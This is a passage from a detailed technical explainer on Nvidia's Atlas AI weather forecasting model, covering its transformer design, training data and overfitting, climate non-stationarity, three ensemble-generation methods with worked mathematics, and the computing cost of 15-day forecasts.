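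Developers of such a model have to run long forecasts to find out which design is better. A six-hour test is quick to run and matches what the network trains on, but a patch size that fails over 15 days would have scored better on it.

### What the network has to work out for itself

The forecasting network has no equations of motion or rules that conserve air, water or energy. It has no mesh, and nothing in its structure represents a sphere. The sine and cosine pattern marks positions on a flat rectangle, so the network has to learn from examples that the top row of the map represents a single point on Earth.

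The flat grid also wastes computation near the poles. A third of the tokens lie beyond 60 degrees north or south, in regions that cover only 13% of the Earth's surface. The training objectives in the Atlas paper weight all grid points equally, so these regions also get a third of the total weight in training, although the test scores weight each point by its area.

The network also does not receive the date, the terrain or a map of land and sea, which go only to the decoder. Its inputs indirectly contain much of this information. Surface pressure is low over mountains, sea surface temperature is set to zero over land, and two states six hours apart show which side of the planet has been warming in the sun.

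Some parts of Atlas do use the Earth's geometry. The decoder pads the edges of its map to account for the Earth's spherical shape, and the training of Atlas-CRPS uses the spherical harmonics found in more specialised designs. But the main forecasting network uses neither, and its results are good evidence that a large transformer can learn the shape of the Earth.

Other simple models have also performed well. Subramanian and colleagues' transformer has 204 million parameters and adjusts for the sphere only by giving each point three-dimensional coordinates and wrapping its attention windows around from east to west. It matched GraphCast after about six hours of training on 32 A100 processors, while GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPUs. *U-Cast* (2026) describes an ensemble model built on a U-Net, an ordinary image-processing network, that did about as well as GenCast on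 average when tested on a coarser grid. However, its developers suspect that ignoring the sphere explains one of its weaknesses, and they suggest a spherical version to fix it.

### The training run

The six-hourly ERA5 states from 1980 to 2019 make up 58,440 time steps. According to the model card, the researchers developed Atlas on the years up to 2016 and checked their choices against 2017 to 2019. They then trained the final version on all 40 years and tested it on 2020. Using 2017 to 2019 for the checks was good practice because it kept the test year out of design decisions such as the patch size. But training on all 40 years left no separate set of years for detecting overfitting in the final run.

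The full data take up 16 terabytes, but the one-degree copies that the forecasting network needs would fit in a little over one. The researchers rescaled each variable using its mean and standard deviation over the whole globe and all the training years. Without this step, geopotential, with values in the tens of thousands, would far outweigh specific humidity, with values of a few thousandths.

Training ran on 32 Nvidia A100 or H100 processors with a batch size of 32, so each processor handled one example at a time. The learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, rose over the first 2,000 steps to 0.000128 and then fell along a cosine curve for 100,000 steps. The researchers call this a cycle. They then reset the learning rate to 80% of its original value and repeated the descent. Atlas-SI, Atlas-EDM and the decoder each trained for three cycles, and Atlas-CRPS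 trained for six.

Training ran for three cycles of 100,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 9.6 million examples in total. The 40 years of data contain 58,440 examples, so the network went through them about 164 times. Atlas-CRPS went through them about 329 times.

When Subramanian and colleagues trained a model with 1.24 billion parameters, it stopped improving as much as predicted after about 14 passes through its data. A 385-million-parameter model did so after about six. Overfitting was the most likely cause, judging by the gap between training and validation error. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, narrowed the gap for the larger model but didn't restore the expected accuracy.

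Atlas-SI and Atlas-EDM may tolerate more repetition because training adds different random noise to each example every time it is used. This protection is only partial, because the network also receives noise-free copies of the two past states, and a large enough network could memorise the right answer from those. Atlas-CRPS has even less protection, since its weather inputs contain no noise. Kossaifi and colleagues list tighter control of overfitting among the likely improvements to their diffusion-based models, so overfitting is probably still a problem.

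One remedy might be to use more of ERA5. Subramanian and colleagues also predicted six hours ahead, but they started from every hour of the day, which gave them about 333,000 examples from 38 years. Neighbouring hours are very similar, so six times as many examples would contain less than six times as much information, but they would give Atlas more variety without requiring new data.

### A changing climate and a fixed rule

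Atlas learns one rule for how the weather changes and applies it to every date. The mathematical justification is stationarity, the assumption that pairs of successive states follow the same probability distribution whenever they occur:

ρ(xⱼ, xⱼ₊₁) = ρ(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) for all times j and k.

Under this assumption, a pair of states from 1983 is as informative about next week's weather as a pair from 2019, and the researchers can pool all 40 years of data.

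Real weather violates the assumption because it varies with the time of day and the season. Kossaifi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving a model the time of day and day of the year. Atlas's decoder receives the sun's angle for this purpose. But these inputs repeat every year, so a model can't use them to detect that the climate has warmed.

In principle, Atlas can work in a warming climate as long as the rule for how the atmosphere changes over six hours stays the same. The laws of physics don't change, and the extra carbon dioxide in the air has little effect over six hours. The greater risk is that warming produces states unlike any in the training data, where the learned rule might not hold. The training record's midpoint is the start of 2000, so a forecast made in 2026 already starts from a noticeably warmer atmosphere than the average training example.

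Earlier AI models show signs of this problem. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) describes a test of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and ECMWF's single-forecast AI model in the climates of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. Their forecasts were generally too warm in 1955, slightly too cold in 2023 and much too cold in 2049, as one would expect if they were biased towards the climate in their training data.

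The evidence on record-breaking weather is more mixed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast predicted records better than AI models did. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. *Beyond the record* (2026) objects that these were all single-forecast models, which tend to predict an average. A fairer question is whether an ensemble gives a record a realistic probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat, including records, although it doesn't rule out worse performance further beyond the training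 data.

Atlas produces ensembles, so the more favourable results are probably the better guide to it. Nvidia's own test can't show whether this is right, because it used 2020, which came immediately after the training period and had much the same climate.

### Learning from single steps

During training, Atlas always starts from true ERA5 states. In a real forecast, it has true states only at the beginning and then works from its own slightly wrong predictions. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can grow with each step because a flawed input leads to a worse output, which becomes the next input.

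The usual remedy is to finish training on forecasts of several steps, so that the network learns to handle its own errors. GraphCast's developers trained it on sequences of two to 12 steps, the longest covering three days. Subramanian and colleagues found that four-step training reduced their model's errors at longer lead times but also blurred fine detail, as training on squared error tends to do.

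Multi-step training is also computationally demanding, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory to work out how to adjust the parameters. ASTRA's final training stage used two-step forecasts and took 276 of the model's 449 processor-hours, according to Choi and Hong. Multi-step training would be even more demanding for Atlas-SI, which, according to NVIDIA's documentation, takes 60 sampling steps by default to produce a single six-hour forecast.

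Atlas remained stable for 60 forecast steps without any multi-step training. This is one of the more useful results in the paper, because it removes a compute-intensive stage that developers usually have to tune by trial and error. To get this stability, the researchers gave up the more accurate six-hour forecasts that smaller patches produced, and they write that they "deliberately sacrificed some near-term skill" when choosing how much noise to use in training. They don't compare Atlas with a fine-tuned version of itself, so some multi-step training might still have improved it.

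### How much has Nvidia shown about scaling?

The researchers remark in the Atlas paper's conclusion that, during early development, forecasts consistently improved as they increased the network's computational complexity. This remark is the paper's direct evidence that scaling up a general-purpose model is enough. The researchers "speculate" that Atlas succeeded because they scaled up the network and separated large and small scales.

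The paper has no scaling curve, which would show Atlas's error at different sizes or amounts of training. Without one, readers can't tell how much each doubling improved accuracy, or whether the gains were already shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. "Computational complexity" is also broader than size, since smaller patches increase it without adding many parameters, and the researchers did run into a limit with patches.

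Other groups have published such curves. Yu and colleagues spent more than 430,000 processor-hours training five weather models at different sizes, and found that error falls as a power law. If D is the amount of data a model has processed during training, counting repeats, its error is roughly

L(D) = αD^(−β),

with β at about 0.51 for the best model, Microsoft's Aurora. Ten times as much training therefore cut the error by a factor of up to 3.2. Larger models did better too, but for a fixed budget, longer training helped more than extra parameters.

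Subramanian and colleagues found equally regular gains as they increased training compute a thousandfold, to 6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Two larger runs, of 3 × 10²⁰ and 2.25 × 10²¹ operations, fell short of the accuracy that this trend predicted. By a rough count, three cycles of Atlas's forecasting network took 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, which is about the scale where the other transformer had levelled off. The two models differ in their grids and training objectives, and Atlas may well have had room to improve with more compute. Still, a model ten times larger, trained on the same 40 years of data, might not be much better.

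The benefits of scale also seem to depend on lead time. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, ran the same family of transformers out to ten days. Extra computing reduced the error at every lead time, but by a much smaller proportion at ten days than at six hours. The pattern also varied between variables. For north–south winds near the ground, more training data was no longer reliably linked to lower error at lead times beyond about a week. The models in all three studies were single-forecast models, so the results may not carry over exactly to ensembles like Atlas.

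Even if scale is sufficient, other approaches may need less computation. ASTRA's specialised attention and training objective let it match GenCast's average accuracy over the first ten days with about a tenth of the training computation.

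## Three ways to generate many possible forecasts

A trained network gives the same output for the same input, so Atlas needs random numbers to produce an ensemble. The network has to turn those numbers into weather changes that are individually plausible and that appear in the ensemble about as often as they would in reality. Adding the random numbers directly to a finished forecast would produce a speckled map that no real atmosphere could produce.

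Kovachki writes the task as a single map,

f: (ξ, z₀, z₋₁) → r₁,

where ξ is a set of random numbers, z₀ and z₋₁ are the present and previous states on the one-degree grid, and r₁ is the coming six-hour change. When the two states stay fixed and ξ varies, the outputs should follow the probability distribution of r₁ given those states. The training record makes this hard because it has only one outcome for each starting point. The weather of a particular morning in 1994 happened once, and the network has to learn what else could have happened from other, roughly similar mornings.

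Nvidia's researchers tried three solutions. Atlas-SI and Atlas-EDM build each change over many passes through the network, while Atlas-CRPS produces it in one. All three networks also receive z₋₁, which the formulas below omit for brevity.

### Stochastic interpolants

Atlas-SI, the most accurate version, uses a method from Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Interpolants and Föllmer Processes*. In Atlas, the method defines a random path from the present state to the coming change:

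Iₜ = α(t)z₀ + β(t)r₁ + σ(t)Wₜ, for t from 0 to 1.

Here t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1 while the network generates one six-hour change. Wₜ is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose value at time t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t. The function α falls from 1 to 0, β rises from 0 to 1, and σ ends at 0. The path therefore starts at z₀ and ends exactly at r₁, with noise in between.

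A single temperature shows how this works, using the linear functions α = 1 − t, β = t and σ = 1 − t. Suppose a place is now one standard deviation warmer than average, so z₀ = 1, and its temperature is about to rise by a fifth of a typical six-hour change, so r₁ = 0.2. At t = 0.5, the mean of the path is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35.

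(Nvidia also used linear functions, but the Atlas paper requires σ to be 0 at both ends, which a linear function can satisfy only if it is 0 throughout. Chen and colleagues require σ to be 0 only at the end and use 1 − t, so Nvidia probably did something similar.)

During training, the computer takes a real pair of z₀ and r₁ from ERA5, picks t and Wₜ at random, and calculates Iₜ. From Iₜ, z₀ and t, the network b tries to predict the drift, which is the rate at which the path should move:

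Rₜ = α′(t)z₀ + β′(t)r₁ + σ′(t)Wₜ,

where the primes denote rates of change. The loss is the average of |b(Iₜ, z₀, t) − Rₜ|².

In the example, the target drift Rₜ is r₁ − z₀ − Wₜ. If Wₜ is 0.5 at the halfway point, the path is at 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 and the target drift is 0.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.3. Moving at that rate for the remaining half unit of time lowers the path by 0.65, to 0.2, which is r₁. With these linear functions, the target drift always points straight at r₁.

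In a real forecast nobody knows r₁, so the computer follows the network's drift instead. It solves the stochastic differential equation

dXₜ = b(Xₜ, z₀, t)dt + σ(t)dWₜ, starting from X₀ = z₀.

Chen and colleagues proved that, with the exact drift, the solutions end with the true distribution of outcomes. To solve the equation, the computer takes many short steps. In the simplest scheme, a step of length h is

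Xₜ₊ₕ = Xₜ + h·b(Xₜ, z₀, t) + σ(t)√h·ξ,

with a fresh Gaussian ξ each time. Atlas-SI uses a somewhat more elaborate scheme of the Runge–Kutta type. At the default of 60 steps per six-hour forecast, a 15-day forecast takes 3,600.

#### Why this squared error doesn't blur the forecast

The early single-forecast models blurred their output because minimizing squared error trained them to predict an average. Atlas-SI also minimizes a squared error, but its network uses the average it predicts only to set the direction of the next short step, and it predicts a new average after every step.

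Suppose the change could equally well be 0.2 or −0.4. At the start, the drift points towards the average of the two, −0.1. Noise then pushes the path up or down. If the path is at 0.8 halfway through, the 0.2 outcome is about 70% likely and the drift points towards 0.02. By t = 0.9, the paths leading to the two outcomes hardly overlap, so the drift points almost exactly at one of them. Each ensemble member ends up close to 0.2 or −0.4 rather than at the average, which would never happen in reality.

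#### Changing the noise after training

Chen and colleagues also showed that users can change the amount of noise in the equation after training, as long as they adjust the drift to match. This would not affect the distribution of forecasts if the network were perfect, but when it is imperfect, some choices limit the effect of its errors better than others. For the linear functions above, their formula for the best choice gives √(1 − t²) instead of 1 − t, or 0.87 instead of 0.5 at the halfway point. The sampling equation in the Atlas paper keeps the original σ, so Nvidia or its users could try this improvement without retraining the network.

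### Diffusion

Atlas-EDM uses diffusion, the method behind GenCast and many image generators. Training adds Gaussian noise to a real change r₁, giving x = r₁ + σξ, where σ is now the noise level. The network s learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of x given the present weather:

s(x, z₀, σ) ≈ ∇ₓ log p(x | z₀, σ).

The score points in the direction in which the noisy change becomes more probable. When r₁ is known, as it is in training, the score is simply −ξ/σ, so the loss is the average of

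|s(r₁ + σξ, z₀, σ) + ξ/σ|².

For example, let r₁ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and ξ = 1. The noisy value is 0.7 and the score is −2. Multiplying the score by σ² gives −0.5, which is exactly the correction that removes the noise. (The Atlas paper prints the loss with the opposite sign on ξ/σ. A network that learned this would point away from likely weather, so it is almost certainly a misprint.)

To make a forecast, the computer starts from pure noise and runs the process in reverse. If the noise level σ(t) grows from 0 to a large value at time T, the equation is

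dXₜ = −2σ(t)σ′(t)s(Xₜ, z₀, t)dt + √(2σ(t)σ′(t)) dW̄ₜ,

which the computer solves from t = T back to t = 0. Here W̄ₜ is a Wiener process that runs backwards in time. Because t is decreasing, the minus sign moves the sample towards higher probability.

Atlas-EDM follows a method that Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2022. The computer tries a step, recalculates the direction at the point it reaches, and then takes the step again using the average of the two directions. According to Kovachki, the steps are proportional to the noise level, so they start long and shorten as the detail emerges.

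#### Diffusion and interpolants set nearly the same problem

Atlas-SI starts from the current weather and Atlas-EDM from pure noise, which seems an important difference. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) argue that the starting point matters for their own model, an ensemble model they adapted from Microsoft's single-forecast model Aurora. Their model's path runs from one atmospheric state to the next. States six hours apart are very similar, so the path starts close to its end, and a network that already predicts states needs little retraining.

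This reasoning doesn't apply to Atlas, because its path ends at a change in the weather rather than a weather state. A map of temperature change looks very different from a map of temperature.

A little algebra also shows that the starting point gives Atlas-SI no extra information. Its network receives z₀ separately, so it could subtract α(t)z₀ from Iₜ. Dividing what is left by β(t) gives

r₁ + (σ(t)√t / β(t))·ξ.

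This is the noisy change that a diffusion model takes as input, with a noise level of (1 − t)/√t for the linear functions. Both networks therefore have to estimate the change from a noisy copy of it and the same past weather.

The methods still differ in how often training uses each noise level, how heavily each level counts in the loss, and how the computer takes its steps. For Atlas-SI, Nvidia draws t uniformly, so with these linear functions the noise would be larger than a typical change in about 38% of training examples. For Atlas-EDM, it draws the noise level from a log-normal distribution. Such settings probably explain why Atlas-SI did better in Nvidia's tests. If so, a better-tuned Atlas-EDM might do as well.

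### Training directly on a forecast score

The Atlas-CRPS network takes z₀ and 3,328 random numbers and produces a complete change in one pass instead of gradually. A separate small network processes the random numbers, and its output adjusts the data inside every transformer block.

This makes forecasting simple, but training then needs a loss that is lowest when the whole ensemble has the right distribution. Nvidia uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which forecasters also use to judge finished ensembles. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that some quantity will be x or less, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

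CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 0 for values below the outcome and 1 otherwise. The score has the same units as the quantity, and lower is better. For a forecast that consists of a single value, it equals the absolute error.

An equivalent form is easier to use in training. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E denotes an average. The error term, E|X − y|, is small when members are close to the outcome. The spread term, ½E|X − X′|, is large when members are far apart, and the minus sign means that spread lowers the score. (The Atlas paper at one point describes this term as a penalty on excessive spread, which is the wrong way round.)

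Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A forecast that always gives 0.5 has an average error of 0.5 and no spread, so it scores 0.5. A forecast that gives 0 or 1 at random has the same average error, but its members are also 0.5 apart on average, so it scores 0.25. Training on the CRPS therefore favours a model that generates both possible outcomes over one that always gives their average.

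#### Calculating the score from a few members

For an ensemble of M members x₁, …, x_M, researchers usually calculate the fair CRPS:

(1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σₘ≠ₙ |xₘ − xₙ|.

The second sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. For an ensemble with members 1 and 4, the spread term is (3 + 3)/4 = 1.5. If the outcome is 2, the errors are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the score is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the outcome is 5, the errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5, so the score is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

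Any outcome between 1 and 4 would have given this forecast a score of 0, so that score doesn't mean the forecast was perfect. The score becomes informative only when researchers average it over many places and dates, as Nvidia did in its tests.

"Fair" means that the average score doesn't depend on the number of members. The ordinary version divides the second sum by 2M². With two members, this halves the spread term, so a network trained on the ordinary version would learn to make its ensembles too narrow. The Atlas paper prints the factor as 1/(M(M − 1)), which is correct only if each pair counts once. The formula as printed would give the ensemble of 1 and 4 a score of −1.5 when the outcome is 2.

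In training, the network makes two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, from the same weather and different random numbers. The main part of the loss is

|f₁ − r₁| + |f₂ − r₁| − |f₁ − f₂|,

summed over every variable and grid point. This is twice the fair CRPS for two members.

### Why scoring each point separately is not enough

Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and it always rains on both or neither. One ensemble has rain in both towns in half of its members and in neither town in the rest. In another, a separate coin toss determines each town's rain. Both ensembles give each town the correct 50%, so they have the same average CRPS, but half the members of the second show rain in only one town, which never happens. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a separate model for every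 location could minimize the CRPS everywhere without capturing any spatial pattern.

In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) used sine waves to demonstrate the problem. They generated a "true" wave and eight forecast waves, all with randomly placed crests. They then varied the wavelength of the forecasts and repeated the experiment 4,000 times. The average CRPS was the same at every wavelength, so training a network on it would not have favored the correct one. When they scored large, medium and small scales separately, the lowest score was at the correct wavelength.

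Kossaifi and colleagues report that models trained on the CRPS tend to produce forecasts with too little energy in short waves. But when ECMWF's researchers trained a model on the pointwise score alone, its forecasts had more fine-scale variation than ERA5, especially in smooth fields such as Z500. These findings are compatible because the pointwise score barely constrains the short waves. Forecasts can have too much or too little energy there, depending on the network and on how the random numbers enter it.

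#### The spectral term

Nvidia's solution is to add a second CRPS, which scores the strength of waves instead of the values at points. Spherical harmonics are a set of standard wave patterns on a sphere, and any global map is a sum of them. Each pattern has a complex coefficient, whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests. If A(x) stands for the magnitudes for a map x, the extra loss is

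λ(|A(f₁) − A(r₁)| + |A(f₂) − A(r₁)| − |A(f₁) − A(f₂)|),

where λ sets how much it counts. In an ensemble that decided the rain separately at every point, neighbouring values would jump up and down, and the short waves would be far too strong. The spectral term would then be large, even though the pointwise score would be fine.

Nvidia had already combined pointwise and spectral scores in an earlier model, which *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes.

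Comparing only the magnitudes of the waves ignores their positions. A sharp front consists of many waves whose crests line up, and a map with the same waves in scrambled positions would show mottled patches instead. The pointwise score partly compensates because it compares values at their actual locations, but neither term directly measures whether the waves line up. Kovachki's slides give a version that compares the full coefficients, including position, but the Atlas paper states that the model uses magnitudes.

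It may not matter much which version Nvidia used. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained small models with twelve different losses on a grid of about one degree, similar to Atlas's. One loss closely resembled Atlas's magnitude score, and another compared full coefficients. Every loss that accounted for scale gave more realistic fine detail than the pointwise CRPS. The magnitude version was among the best for most variables, by a small margin.

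The weighting mattered more. An unweighted spectral term constrained short waves less well than losses that gave each scale its own weight. Once the researchers weighted the spectral terms by wavelength and variable, the results were very similar. Atlas's formula applies a single weight to all wavelengths and variables. Nvidia rescales each variable first, but this doesn't balance long waves against short ones, so Atlas-CRPS might benefit from weighting by wavelength too.

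The spectral term also works only on the one-degree grid. Nvidia trained the decoder, which supplies the finer detail, without it.

#### How ECMWF and Google DeepMind dealt with the same problem

ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS and Google DeepMind's FGN are ensemble models also trained on the CRPS, but they use different methods to keep the forecast weather coherent.

AIFS-CRPS (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) receives separate random numbers at every point of its internal grid, so it is the most exposed to speckle. Unlike Atlas, it has a safeguard against the risk Zhdanov and colleagues raise, that remnants of old detail build up from step to step. It smooths the previous state to a grid of roughly 2.5 degrees before adding the predicted change, so the network has to recreate the fine detail each time.

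ECMWF later added a loss that scores large and small scales separately. In a test on forecasts for every day of 2019, this loss brought the fine-scale variation closer to ERA5 and left the ordinary scores almost unchanged. The operational ensemble now uses this loss. A good CRPS or other headline score is therefore poor evidence that a model's maps are spatially realistic.

FGN uses only 32 random numbers per step, shared by every location, and has no spectral term or separate scoring of scales. Each random number changes the forecast everywhere at once, which makes it difficult for the network to give neighbouring points unrelated errors. Alet and colleagues suggest that, under this constraint, the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how locations vary together. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but FGN did well on tests of averages and maxima over whole regions,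 which pointwise training doesn't target. The constraint may also be too tight. Some humidity forecasts have faint honeycomb patterns that match the model's internal mesh.

| Model | Random numbers per six-hour step | Main safeguard against incoherent detail | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | At least one for each of about 40,000 points | Smoothing of the previous state, later also separate scores for large and small scales | Too much fine-scale variation before the new loss |
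| FGN | 32, shared by all points | The small number of random numbers | Honeycomb patterns in some variables |
| Atlas-CRPS | 3,328, shared by all points | Score for the strength of each wave | Ensembles too narrow |

Kossaifi and colleagues say that the spectral term lets them avoid restricting the noise as FGN does. Atlas-CRPS uses 3,328 random numbers, about a hundred times as many as FGN, but that is still tiny compared with the 4.9 million values in the output, and, as the paper describes the network, all locations share them. Some of the coherence of Atlas-CRPS's forecasts may therefore come from sharing a small set of random numbers, as FGN's does. Nvidia gives no results for a version without the spectral term, which would help show how much the term and the shared noise each contribute.

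The researchers also say that the spectral term makes another of ECMWF's precautions unnecessary. When all members but one match the outcome exactly, the fair CRPS is 0 however wrong the last member is. If the outcome is 2, an ensemble of 2 and 4 scores 0, and so does an ensemble of 2 and 400, so training does nothing to correct the stray member. ECMWF uses a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which gives the ensemble of 2 and 400 a score of about 5. In Atlas, a wildly wrong member would usually also have waves of the wrong strength, which the spectral term can penalize. The spectral term has the same flaw for each wave, but the pointwise and spectral scores are unlikely to fail together.

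#### Why Atlas-CRPS's ensembles are too narrow

In Nvidia's tests, the members of Atlas-CRPS stayed too close together, so its forecasts were overconfident. In theory, the CRPS for a single quantity is lowest when the spread is right. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that in practice the error term dominates the spread term during training. They note that FourCastNet 3 behaved the same way.

FGN gives good reason to doubt that this problem is inherent to the CRPS. FGN was also trained on the fair CRPS with two members, and its spread closely matched its errors at all lead times. This match is partly due to FGN combining four separately trained networks, whose disagreements add spread, and to the last stage of its training, which used forecasts of up to eight steps.

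Overfitting seems at least as likely an explanation, since Atlas-CRPS went through its training data so many times. A network that has partly memorised what happened next has little uncertainty left on the training examples, so it learns to produce a narrow ensemble. It then also produces a narrow ensemble for new weather, where the outcome is uncertain. Google DeepMind's researchers encountered overfitting as they enlarged FGN, and halved the weight of geopotential in the loss to limit it. Nvidia could test this explanation by comparing the ensemble's spread on training years with its spread-to-error ratio on 2020.

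### What the three methods share and trade

The three versions of Atlas have the same one-degree grid, decoder, patch size and basic transformer, and none was trained on forecasts of more than one step. They differ as follows.

| | Atlas-SI | Atlas-EDM | Atlas-CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | Direction of the path towards the change | Score of a noisy change | The change itself |
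| Starting point for each six-hour step | Present state | Pure noise | Present state and 3,328 random numbers |
| Network passes for each six-hour step | Many | Many | One |
| Forecasts for each training example | One | One | Two |
| Training cycles | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Parameters in the forecasting network | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 3.3 billion |

The main advantage of Atlas-CRPS is speed, since it needs only one pass for each step. But training it takes about four times as many forward passes as training the other versions, because it uses twice as many cycles and makes two forecasts per example.

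A single-pass model also uses little enough compute to make multi-step training practical. Both AIFS-CRPS and FGN use multi-step training, which Alet and colleagues found helpful but not essential for FGN.

An advantage of diffusion is that users can steer it. Because the score is a direction of increasing probability, they can add a second direction that favours a chosen outcome. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest using this to generate only ensemble members in which a particular hazard strikes a particular region. An emergency planner could then study a dangerous but unlikely storm without running thousands of ordinary forecasts to find one. However, Kossaifi and colleagues don't demonstrate this with Atlas, and according to NVIDIA's model card, the released package contains only the stochastic-interpolant and CRPS versions.

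The methods can also be combined. Xaurora generates its forecasts with a stochastic interpolant, like Atlas-SI, but Walt and colleagues trained it with the fair CRPS on forecasts of many steps. This would normally require a great deal of memory, because each six-hour step contains a series of sampling steps. They stored partly finished forecasts and advanced each one by a single six-hour step at a time, so a training update took the same amount of computation however far ahead the forecast had reached. Xaurora also needs only ten sampling steps, while Atlas-SI uses 60 by default.

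#### Short-range skill against stability

Kossaifi and colleagues found an apparent trade-off in the diffusion-based versions of Atlas. Training on a wide range of noise levels produced excellent forecasts for roughly the first week, but often less skillful ones at longer lead times. They chose settings that gave up some early skill to keep the later days stable. The paper gives no figures for the rejected settings, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost.

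They don't explain the trade-off either, but they expect better noise schedules and less overfitting to reduce it, which suggests a possible cause. At very high noise levels, the noisy change is almost useless, so the network has to predict from the two noise-free past states alone. It could most easily memorise the answers in these examples, and a wider range of noise levels would include more of them. Memorised patterns might do little harm while the forecast still resembles real weather, but they might do more harm once the network is predicting from its own imperfect output.

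Atlas-SI beat GenCast in the first week of the forecast even though Nvidia had deliberately given up some accuracy over that period, which makes the result more impressive.

#### Is Atlas robust to the choice of method?

Kossaifi and colleagues describe their design as robust to the choice of probabilistic method. The evidence supports a modest form of this claim, since all three versions stayed stable for 15 days and did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables. The methods have such different losses that Atlas is unlikely to work only because its network happens to suit one of them.

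The choice of method still affected the results. Atlas-SI beat GenCast, Atlas's main AI competitor, for about a week, while Atlas-EDM was roughly level with it on most variables and behind on Z500. Atlas-CRPS was behind GenCast for the first two days and ahead at around days eight to ten. Walt and colleagues describe the interpolant and diffusion versions as performing similarly. That is fair as a broad summary, but the difference between them determines whether Atlas beats GenCast.

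Atlas-CRPS also needed a larger network, twice as many training cycles and a spectral term from Nvidia's more specialised models. A stricter test would change only the loss. ECMWF did this by training otherwise identical models on three scoring rules, and their skill was about the same outside the tropics.

Nvidia also reports only one trained model of each kind, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Google DeepMind, for example, had to replace one of its FGN training runs because it produced a number of unstable forecasts, even though it differed from the others only in its random starting values.

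## Running a 15-day forecast: starting data, computing time and access

Atlas's three versions differ far more in running time than in accuracy. On one Nvidia A100 processor, a single 15-day ensemble member takes about an hour and a half with Atlas-SI and a little over three minutes with Atlas-CRPS. Both versions need a starting analysis, which still usually comes from a physics-based forecasting centre.

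### A run in Earth2Studio

Earth2Studio is Nvidia's free Python package for running AI weather models. A user picks a model, a source of starting data, a start date and a number of steps, and a basic forecast takes a few lines of code. Atlas joined the package on 27 January 2026, the day after its launch, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. Users can run ECMWF's AI ensemble, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and others the same way and compare them with Atlas. NVIDIA's *earth2studio.models.px* does not list GenCast, so anyone who wants to repeat Nvidia's main comparison has to run GenCast separately.

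For a forecast that starts at noon, Atlas takes in all 75 variables on the quarter-degree grid at 6 a.m. and noon, and returns the same variables for 6 p.m. Atlas-SI uses 60 sampling steps by default to produce this output, and users can change that number with a single setting.

At four bytes per number, each global state in the output takes up 311 megabytes. One 15-day forecast, including its starting state, takes up 19 gigabytes, and an ensemble of 56 forecasts, the size Nvidia used in its tests, takes up just over a terabyte. Most users will want to save only a few variables.

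#### Why the software has to carry the forecast forward

Atlas carries a coarse, one-degree state forward alongside the detailed one, but its output includes only the detailed state, so users can't feed it back in by hand. For forecasts longer than one step, NVIDIA tells them to run the model's iterator, code that produces one detailed state at a time and keeps the coarse one between steps.

It may seem that the coarse state needn't be kept, because shrinking the detailed output would recreate it. In the earlier notation, there are two ways to get the next coarse state:

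z₁ = z₀ + r₁, or z₁ = B(x₀ + D(r₁, x₀)).

The next coarse state can be computed by adding the predicted coarse change to the old coarse state, or by decoding the change to full resolution and then reducing the result to coarse resolution. Both methods would give the same result if the decoder were perfect, but it makes small errors, which the second method would pass back to the forecasting network at every step. Nvidia's software probably uses the first method, which keeps those errors out of the coarse forecast.

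A user who interrupts a forecast therefore cannot resume it exactly from the saved maps alone. Anyone who changes the weather partway through, for instance to test a different storm track, would also have to change the coarse state to match.

### What a forecast costs to compute

Kossaifi and colleagues report how long one forecast step takes on a single A100. If these times are for one ensemble member, multiplying them by the number of steps and the number of members gives the computing time for a full forecast.

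| Model | Time per step | Period covered by a step | Steps for 15 days | One member | 56 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-SI | 94 s | 6 hours | 60 | 94 min | 88 GPU-hours |
| Atlas-EDM | 88 s | 6 hours | 60 | 88 min | 82 GPU-hours |
| Atlas-CRPS | 3.3 s | 6 hours | 60 | 3.3 min | 3 GPU-hours |
| GenCast | 140 s | 12 hours | 30 | 70 min | 65 GPU-hours |

A GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour. Ensemble members don't depend on each other, so users can divide them among several processors. Eight A100s would finish 56 members in about 11 hours with Atlas-SI and 23 minutes with Atlas-CRPS. A service that issues new forecasts several times a day would need more or faster processors to use Atlas-SI.

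#### Is Atlas cheaper than GenCast?

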